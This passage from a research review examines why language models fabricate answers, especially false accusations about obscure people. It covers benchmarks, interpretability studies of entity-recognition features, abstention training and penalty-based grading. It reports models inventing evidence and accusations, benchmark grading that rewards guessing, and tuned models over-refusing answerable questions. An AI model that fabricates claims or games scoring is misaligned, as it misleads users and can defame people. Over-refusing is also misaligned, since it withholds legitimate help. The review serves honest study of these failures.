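*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested newer assistants, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. Part of that increase may come from the change of task, since the two strongest versions asked for a piece of writing instead of an answer. The researchers also read 240 replies that supported false claims. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article.

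Reasoning helped a little, although Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training made models abstain less. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 55% to 67%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model disagreeing with claims more often, whether or not they were true.

A question can also assume that something exists, as all three Corrowin questions do. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Six assistants treated the inventions as real in 16% of replies when asked whether they existed, and in 33% when asked what they meant. The gap was far larger for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on its low reasoning setting, which accepted about 5% of invented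 names as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a location or similar information for 80% when asked about a place.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, failing to abstain on 7% of questions about whether an invented name existed and only 1% of questions about its date. The scoring may have lowered the second figure, because a reply that gave no date but accepted that the thing existed counted as abstaining. If the question were about Corrowin's conviction, a reply that accepted the conviction would still be damaging, even if it gave no date.

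Chatbots with web search can do better. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports on 30 questions that the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, though AI summaries above search results did worse. A new falsehood about an obscure councillor probably lacks the published corrections that widespread propaganda often has. Search can still help if it finds nothing, since Jung and Gonen noticed that empty results often led chatbots to abstain.

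Even so, in a test before the 2026 Scottish election, the chatbot Replika made up an accusation of nepotism against a candidate, according to *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026). The article does not quote the question, so it is unclear whether the wording suggested a scandal.

### Party, fame and name

GPT-4o's responses also varied with the parties involved. It accepted about 20% of the conference falsehoods when the two parties were the Left and the center-left SPD, but only 4% to 5% when one was the AfD and the other was the Left or the center-right CDU. Plausibility probably explains some of this difference, since a speech at a friendly party's conference is easier to believe. In the study of party positions, GPT-4o rejected falsehoods about the AfD more readily than those about other parties, even when its direct answers suggested that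 it didn't know the AfD's position. This could be a bias against the AfD or a general tendency to challenge claims about controversial parties. When GPT-4o had answered all the direct questions correctly, its rate of consistent rejection was highest for the AfD (57%), followed by the Left (52%).

The best evidence on fame comes from Jung and Gonen, who compared invented things with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the token collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across models and question types, abstention on invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with abstention on rare things and 0.32 with abstention on common ones. An invented senator may therefore be a fair stand-in for an obscure real one. But the benchmark leaves out people, and the two German studies used only party leaders and parties. None of these experiments repeated an accusation while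 changing only the person's name or fame, so the prediction that obscure people face the greatest risk still lacks a direct test.

### The cost of distrusting every question

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that making a model check the premises of every question before answering usually worsens its answers to ordinary questions. They tried several methods on four sets of questions, some with false premises and some without. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models they tested, scored every reply from 1 to 5, including its own. To get a 5, a reply had to clearly correct a false premise or, if the premise was true, answer normally without needless doubt.

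To estimate how often false premises occur in practice, the team read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found one in about 13. They then weighted the average scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × (false-premise score) + 0.87 × (true-premise score)

The table applies this formula to the paper's results for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without any supporting documents.

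| Method | Full marks, false premise | Full marks, true premise | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Look for false assumptions first | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |
| Instructions optimized on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Instructions optimized on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |

Checking for false assumptions before answering corrected most of the myths but also rejected nearly all the sound questions. With these scores, it would beat direct answering only if more than about 60% of questions had a false premise. The last row is more encouraging, because those instructions corrected many more myths than direct answering did and made ordinary answers only slightly worse.

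Fact-checking was the weak point. Asked to judge individual premises about cancer, Gemini rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. OLMo 3 7B rejected every false premise but accepted only 17% of the true ones, so it came close to rejecting everything. On simpler facts from a public database, Gemini accepted 74% of the true premises, and web search raised this only to 76%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot prove.

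A checker like this would protect Corrowin, but it might also tell a voter that a councillor with a real fraud conviction had never been convicted. If the model has no information about the councillor, it should say that it can't confirm a conviction. The scoring scale gives that reply only 3 out of 5 when the premise is false. This makes sense for cancer myths, where doctors know the answer, but for obscure people the scale would reward a model for declaring someone innocent without evidence.

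The overall score also weights all mistakes equally, whereas an invented conviction can do far more harm than an unhelpful reply. Nobody has measured how many questions about accusations rest on false premises, so the share could be well above 13%. Stricter checking may therefore be worth its drawbacks for accusations against obscure people, even though it is a poor rule for questions in general.

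### What may carry over to base models

All the models in these experiments were assistants. The "base counterparts" that *PhantomBench* compares with medical and legal models are general-purpose assistants, not base models in the sense used here. The experiments therefore don't measure how often a base model accepts a false premise.

These tests show that a model can state a fact correctly and still accept a question that contradicts it. A base model could plausibly do the same, because a question about the date of a conviction makes a date a likely continuation, whatever else the model has learned. It is uncertain whether a base model would do so more often than an assistant, since tuning can teach a model to correct its users but also to agree with them. The tendency to answer "Yes" and the differences between parties could also come from pretraining, tuning or both.

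Researchers could test more directly whether a base model distinguishes true premises from false ones by measuring the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. After "When was Senator Corrowin convicted of fraud?", they could add up the probabilities of continuations that begin with a date and compare that total with the total for continuations that begin by denying the conviction. They could then repeat the comparison with questions about real convictions. The results would depend on the text before the question, as they do in any test of a base model.

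## What studies of model internals show

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format. The model continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When the researchers used the format and asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name.

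Both answers came from the same weights, so the difference must come from the prompt. But one prompt was an unfinished sentence and the other a question, so they differed in wording as well as format. The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned model, as if it were a base model, and a real base model might behave differently.

### A default that known names switch off

To explain the second answer, the researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognizable, such as sports or first names. They then traced how each feature raised or lowered the probability of the reply's first token.

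Features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely. A group of features that the researchers labeled "can't answer" had a stronger opposing effect and made an apology the most likely opening. These features are active when an assistant admits that it lacks information. They are also active when it questions the premise of a request, so they could matter for loaded questions about convictions.

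Features that respond to the conversation format directly activate the "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is about. Features for unfamiliar names also activate them, and seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. The model therefore only has to detect when a name is known, not that Batkin is unknown. In a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Without the conversation format, much of the default tendency to abstain is presumably missing, which would explain the pickleball answer.

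The researchers tested this account by changing the features artificially. When they raised the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they lowered those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model abstain about Jordan, and changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They presented only prompts for which their method worked and acknowledged that it failed on many others.

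### A familiar name and an unknown fact

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the same model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

Several of the "known answer" features were active for the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for the Jordan question. Strongly suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off abstention, even though the model could not name one of his papers. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible continuation.

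The researchers did not study accusations, but the same failure could occur there. Suppose a senator has been in the news for twenty years, and one local newspaper once reported an ethics complaint against her. Her name might be familiar enough to switch off abstention even though the model never learned what the complaint was about, and the model could then invent the details. The "can't answer" features would stay on for a question about the invented Senator Corrowin, while for Richard Nixon the model would have plenty of real information to draw on. An assistant may therefore be most likely to falsely accuse moderately famous people, along with very famous people when the question concerns a minor episode. A base model probably has no strong default toward abstaining, so obscure people should still be most at risk there.

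### Directions for known and unknown names

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether the features for unfamiliar names come from pretraining or from tuning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in base models. They used sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that describe a model's internal state in simpler terms. At each token, every layer of the model (one of its successive processing steps) produces a long list of numbers, or vector. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this vector, x, as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

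x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the number of a's above zero, so only a few directions are active on any one token. Researchers call each component a latent and infer what it represents from the text that activates it. Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models using autoencoders trained on the base versions' activations on pretraining text, so the latents reflect what pretraining produced.

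The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The team discarded the rest. This sorting is imperfect because a model can correctly guess a fact about a name that did not appear in its training data.

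Each latent then received a score for how well it picked out unknown names:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

If a latent is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones, its score is 0.70. The team wanted latents that worked for all four types of name, so it ranked them by their lowest score across the types. A latent that scored 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 for all four types. To find latents for known names, the team reversed the subtraction.

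The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for unknown names is active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The top latent for known names is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name latents were more active on these titles and the known-name latents were less active.

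Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. The model already declined to answer some of them. Adding a large amount of the unknown-name direction to its internal state, a technique called steering, made it decline almost every question about all four types of name. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model then stated that Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born on August 1, 1994. When the team altered the weights so that the model could no longer write anything in the unknown-name direction, it declined far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

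The simplest interpretation is that a base model already has an internal signal for unfamiliar names, and that tuning connects this signal to abstaining. This would explain why a base model invents answers despite having the signal. In its training text, an unfamiliar name is seldom followed by "I don't know", so the signal would do little to make those words more likely.

The signal seems to affect how the model looks up facts. When a model completes a sentence about a film, components called attention heads carry facts from the film's name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. Some of these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. In a question about Corrowin, the model would therefore probably draw less on her name and more on words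 such as "accused" and "misconduct". This is an inference from results on films and songs, but it suggests why answers about obscure people might depend mostly on the general pattern of such questions, as argued earlier.

Asking a model directly whether it knows a name is less informative. When the team asked the model if it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

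The team also searched the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, for latents that distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. The best latent did this with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary web text, this latent activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The chat model may therefore be reusing a pattern it learned from news reports during pretraining.

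### Steering compared with normal operation

Steering can push a latent far outside its normal range, and the model may then abstain for reasons that play no part in its usual operation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-tested the two main latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering again raised abstention, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then changed the unknown-name latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by just 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it beyond any value it reached without steering raised abstention by 12 points.

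Che and Li also swapped latents' values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of those about unknown names and 10% of those about known ones, a gap of 30 points. If copying a latent's value from the unknown-name questions into the known-name questions raises abstention there from 10% to 25%, the copy reproduces half of the gap. Copying the other way shows how much of the gap disappears without the latent's usual value. Che and Li did this with the two published latents and with a broader direction, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names.

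| What the researchers exchanged | Share of gap reproduced | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four results for the published latents differs reliably from zero. The broader directions had larger effects. In Llama, adding the direction was almost enough to produce abstention by itself, but removing it made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminated more than half of the gap, but adding it reproduced only about a quarter.

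The name used for something can affect a model's accuracy in ways that a single latent doesn't capture. Che and Li asked about the same things under a common name and a rare one, such as a video game's full title and its abbreviation. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name latent recovered none of it.

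There is therefore strong evidence that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but only weak evidence that these particular latents are why an assistant normally abstains. Anthropic's experiments are open to a similar doubt because they also needed unusually large changes. Che and Li cite two other re-tests from 2026 with similar results. One found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the direction that controls whether the model declines to answer, and the other found that steering single features did not improve calibration in a Qwen model.

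### The margin between answering and abstaining

A model's internal signal that a question has no answer helps the reader only if it changes what the model writes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how often it does in ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked a necessary fact.

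Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", from all the others. They defined a margin:

margin = highest logit among the other tokens − highest logit among the abstaining tokens

A margin above zero means that the model favors answering. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the Corrowin example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.45 and the "I" of "I don't know" had 0.02, so the margin was ln(0.45/0.02), or 3.1. Qwen 3.5 4B had a similar margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, which means its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token.

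The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and collections. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance. The models' internal states therefore contained a good deal of information about which questions were unanswerable.

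Even so, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin above zero, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also favored abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions. Requiring a larger margin before answering would prevent some fabricated answers, but it would also suppress more correct ones.

### Why the late correction often loses

A model predicts the next token from an internal state to which attention heads and blocks called MLPs add their output in each layer. Because this state is a sum, Nguyen and colleagues could divide the margin into contributions from individual heads and blocks. To find the ones that mattered, they attached an adjustable gate to each and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate,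 and kept the components whose gates resisted. They named these components, which made up about 5% of the total in a typical model, the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

Components that favor answering tend to come earlier than those that favor abstaining. Counting from the first layer, answering components outnumbered abstaining ones by more than two to one in every model at 60% to 70% of the way through the layers. The counts became nearly equal only in the last tenth. On unanswerable questions, the components' combined contribution favored answering until about 80% of the way through, whether or not the model eventually abstained. After that, the total fell sharply when the model was going to abstain. When it was going to answer, the total kept rising until about 90% and then fell too late or too little for the model to abstain.

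For example, early layers might add 6 to the margin and late layers might subtract 4, leaving a total of 2, so the model answers. The correction fails because it is too small. Starting late doesn't itself change the sum, but it is probably one reason the correction is small, since few layers are left in which it can grow.

The researchers tested the strength of the two groups by multiplying their outputs. Multiplying the abstaining components' outputs by up to 3 cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrong abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Multiplying the answering components' outputs by 10 to 1,000 eliminated almost all wrong abstentions. The abstaining components never came close to eliminating answers to unanswerable questions, so they seem to be weaker as well as later.

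Removing the answering components mostly turned abstentions into answers, although on this account it should have made the model abstain more. It also reduced AUROC by an average of 0.17. Besides pushing the model toward an answer, these components apparently carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the model loses that information when they are removed.

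The information in the circuit is still useful. A small classifier using the contributions of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced wrong abstentions from 32% to 13%. So the models fail to abstain partly because they make poor use of information they already have.

The study did not include base models or test questions about people separately, and this matters for accusations only if the same thing happens with questions about people. If tuning creates the late correction, a base model would have the early push toward an answer with little to oppose it. That would fit how base models behave, but researchers would have to repeat the gating experiment on base models to find out.

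### How much comes from pretraining

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much of an assistant's mechanism for declining to answer already exists in its base model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, emphasize what tuning leaves unchanged. They asked tuned models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong without abstaining. They then used a simple classifier to find the neurons, the model's smallest processing units, whose activity best predicted a wrong answer. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict wrong answers.

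The same classifiers still distinguished wrong answers from right ones well above chance when the team applied them to the six base models. Tuning had also changed these neurons less than most others, by a wide margin in one Mistral model and a smaller one in the Gemma and Llama models. The classifiers worked less consistently on questions about invented things. They were right 72% to 97% of the time in five tuned models but only 43% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance.

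Amplifying the neurons generally made tuned models accept more false premises, such as that cats have feathers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply with the user. If so, the same neurons could contribute to a model accepting a claim about a conviction that never happened.

A re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict errors and that suppressing them as a group changes accuracy. But it also found that many other neurons carry the same information, and that no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The neurons are associated with fabricating answers, not with declining to answer. A base model and the assistant tuned from it could therefore share the mechanism that produces invented answers, even if tuning creates the mechanism that suppresses them.

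Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also found that tuning preserves some of a base model's internals and changes others. Base and tuned models stored facts in nearly the same places. A test built from the internal states of the Llama 3.1 8B base model to tell true statements from false ones also worked on its assistant version. On the assistant, it classified 96% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 95% for a test built from the assistant's own internal states. But the internal patterns linked to refusing harmful requests differed between base and tuned models.

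Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for what chat tuning adds to a model. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Ferrando and colleagues found the unknown-name direction. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of latents but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction in the base model has almost zero length, the latent seems to belong only to the chat model. Earlier crosscoders often misclassified shared latents as chat-only, but the team used a training method that largely avoids this error.

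Some chat-only latents are active when a user states something false or leaves out necessary information, and others concern the limits of the model's knowledge. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat template tokens. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the conversation format itself activates the "can't answer" features. Minder and colleagues also found that the two versions' predictions differed over three times as much near the start of a reply as over the whole reply. A reply usually turns into either an accusation or an abstention near its start.

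However, a crosscoder can't show whether tuning created a latent or made an existing one active in new situations, which is the question in dispute. Itai and colleagues found that the directions for abstaining when knowledge is missing and when a question is ambiguous share a component, but they studied only tuned models, so their results can't answer that question either.

The findings are compatible if models learn to detect unfamiliar names during pretraining, and tuning creates most of the link between detecting one and answering "I have no information". Base models sometimes decline too, so tuning can't be the only source of that link. A prompt might also create it temporarily. To test this, researchers could give a base model several examples in which real names get answers and invented names get "I don't know", then see whether it declines to answer about new invented names while still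 answering about real ones.

If the connection that tuning adds depends heavily on the chat template, an assistant used without its template may lose much of its protection against inventing accusations. Someone who pastes the opening of a news report about Senator Corrowin into a plain text-completion tool could get an invented scandal, even though the same model would have abstained in a chat window.

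## Experiments in training models to abstain

If a base model already detects unfamiliar names, developers who want it to abstain mainly have to teach it to say "I don't know" when one appears. The training examples have to match what that particular model knows. For a question about a small town's mayor, the target answer should be the mayor's name if the model learned it in pretraining and "I don't know" if it didn't.

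### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Developers usually begin with a large set of questions that have known answers. They put each question to the model, often several times, and compare its replies with the known answers. They then replace the answers to the questions it gets wrong with "I don't know" and leave the rest unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on the whole set makes the model more likely to answer new questions it would get right and to say "I don't know" to those it would get wrong.

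Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each. It gets 550 right every time and 250 wrong every time, so developers can easily sort these into questions it should answer and questions it should abstain on. The other 200, which it gets right only some of the time, are harder to sort. If the developers keep the answers to all 200, they train the model to guess, and if they replace them all with "I don't know", they train it to withhold answers that are often correct. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists both too much abstaining and too much fabrication as risks of this kind of training.

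According to *Know Your Limits*, one team replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" in 2023, and the best-known version of this procedure, R-Tuning, followed in 2024. Large developers adopted similar methods. Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) describes how the company generated questions from passages of the model's pretraining data, sampled the model's answers, and trained it to decline questions where those answers were informative but consistently wrong. Google's Gemma 2 report (2024) gives less detail about the method, but notes that including hedged answers and refusals in the tuning data improved scores for factual accuracy.

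Yes/no questions about accusations would need special care, because a model could often answer them correctly without any information about the person. In the earlier example, where 3% of politicians had faced a public accusation, a model that always answered "No" would be right 97% of the time, and the sorting step would count nearly all of those answers as knowledge. Questions about details, such as who made an accusation and when, are much harder to answer correctly by guessing.

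Developers also have to choose where in a reply the model admits it doesn't know. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared placing a special "I don't know" token at the start of the reply, at the end, and in place of an answer. Placing it at the end worked best overall, probably because the model can then use the answer it has just written to judge whether it knew it. This is fine if software removes the flagged answer before anyone reads it. Otherwise, a reader would see the whole invented story about Senator Corrowin before the "I don't know".

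### Tuning that teaches fabrication

Ordinary tuning data can teach a model to guess rather than abstain. Suppose a contractor from a small town writes the question "Who chairs the town's planning committee?" and gives the correct name. If the base model never learned that name, it can lower its loss only by producing a specific answer it has no basis for. One such example does little harm, but thousands could teach the model to answer questions about unfamiliar people confidently. Fact-checking the data would not reveal the problem, because every answer is true.

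For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tuned a pretrained model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, its tendency to fabricate grew roughly in proportion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes the result by saying that such tuning can reduce fabrication at first and increase it later, so stopping early may avoid much of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also proposed changing the answers to the unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", which makes those examples useful rather than harmful.

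*From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the finished model. It ranked tuning examples by their estimated effect on how likely a model was to abstain on 300 unanswerable questions. One example near the top asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal because she is fictional. One near the bottom asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer is a bluff about "atmospheric and thematic similarities".

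The researchers then retrained four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after changing a selected 2.5% of the tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with confident answers made the models abstain on fewer. Both effects were larger than when randomly chosen examples were rewritten. So a developer who finds bluffing answers in the tuning data should probably replace them rather than delete them.

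### Questions wrongly declined

Training a model to abstain often makes it abstain too much. *Know Your Limits* cites two teams who found in 2024 that supervised fine-tuning made models decline more questions they should have answered. Both teams reduced the problem with direct preference optimization, training the model to prefer answering when it had the knowledge and abstaining when it did not. One of them also got better results by training a small set of added weights than by changing the whole model. The developers of R-Tuning argued that a model that learns to abstain on one subject will do so on others, but another team found that such tuning carried over poorly.

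*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how tuning models to abstain reduces the number of questions they answer correctly from retrieved documents. A tuned 3-billion-parameter model called Trust-Align answered 22.7% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 49.1% for its baseline. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. Accuracy on the questions the models attempted changed little, going from 50.3% to 52.2% for the smaller model and from 60.5% to 57.4% for the larger. If all these figures cover the same answerable questions, the smaller model went from attempting about 98% of them to about 43%.

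The smaller model became better at abstaining when a question had no answer, but in the process it discarded right and wrong answers almost equally. If it had learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen sharply.

A model may choose an "unknown" option regardless of what the option means. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added such an option to true/false and multiple-choice questions. Models chose it just as often when the researchers replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The paper attributes this to instruction tuning. The models may still abstain for good reasons at times, since in one experiment they abstained on 85.1% of the questions where "Unknown" was correct. But a test that offers an explicit option to abstain can overstate how well a model recognizes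 what it doesn't know.

### Why exam-style grading favors guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and both an error and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, in which the one that always guesses outscores the one that abstains when uncertain. Of the ten well-known benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an answer with some fabrication might still score higher than an abstention.

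This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure how much fabrication the tests cause. A test score affects a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and to subtract t/(1−t) points for an error. "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

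p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for two levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Answer with a 60% chance of being right | Answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and abstaining is better. The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but then answering would be better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeded 67%, rather than 75%.

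Some human exams already work this way, including several Indian entrance exams. The paper recommends using the same rule in the main benchmarks, as well as in special tests for hallucination, because developers care most about the main ones. It says an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, but considers this impractical. That is a serious limitation for accusations, because even a threshold of 0.9 permits an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being false. That risk may be acceptable for a trivia question but not for a claim that a councillor committed fraud.

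### Training with penalties

Penalties help only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B, an assistant model, on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They scored a right answer 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, which is the earlier rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

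The team tried four approaches. The simplest was to state the threshold in the prompt, and another was reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. The other two left the answering model unchanged and determined afterwards whether to show its answer. A filter used the original model to judge whether the answer was true, converted its response to a probability, and released the answer only if this was above the threshold. A selector made the same decision using a version of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked as right or wrong. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and gives the best-scoring of four reinforcement learning variants.

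| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

When the threshold was only stated, the model still answered most questions and got many of them wrong. Reinforcement learning roughly halved the error rate on TriviaQA, but it also cut the number of correct answers from about 45 to 22 per 100 questions. The selector kept about 26 correct answers and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, which was not used to train any of the methods, every method scored worse than a system that always abstains.

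The error rates are somewhat too high because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. In a sample of 150 responses, the team found 40 that had been marked wrong but were right. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages reinforcement learning, which used 504 training questions while the selector used 2,000. However, the reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours in total, and the selector runs took about two.

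Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can teach a model the value of abstaining only if the model sometimes abstains. Reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. If all the replies are answers, a larger penalty under this rule lowers the scores of right and wrong answers by the same amount, so the comparison does not change. In the Corrowin example, the base model begins with "I don't know" 2% of the time, so about 85% of groups of eight replies would contain no abstention.

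*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that starting with supervised examples of abstaining can improve abstention if developers use them carefully. It also found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

In an earlier experiment that bears directly on the grading argument, Terven and colleagues trained some versions of Qwen3-14B with penalties for errors and others with exam-style rewards, where errors and abstentions both earned 0. They then scored both kinds with penalties, at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. On TriviaQA, the versions trained with penalties averaged 0.03 and the exam-trained versions −0.13. On NQ-Open, the averages were −0.04 and −0.35. The results confirm that exam-style rewards can leave a model worse, under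 penalty scoring, than one that never answers, although the gap between the two kinds is unsurprising because a model should do better on the rule it trained with.

### Announcing penalties in the prompt

Users and companies often can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that listed payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

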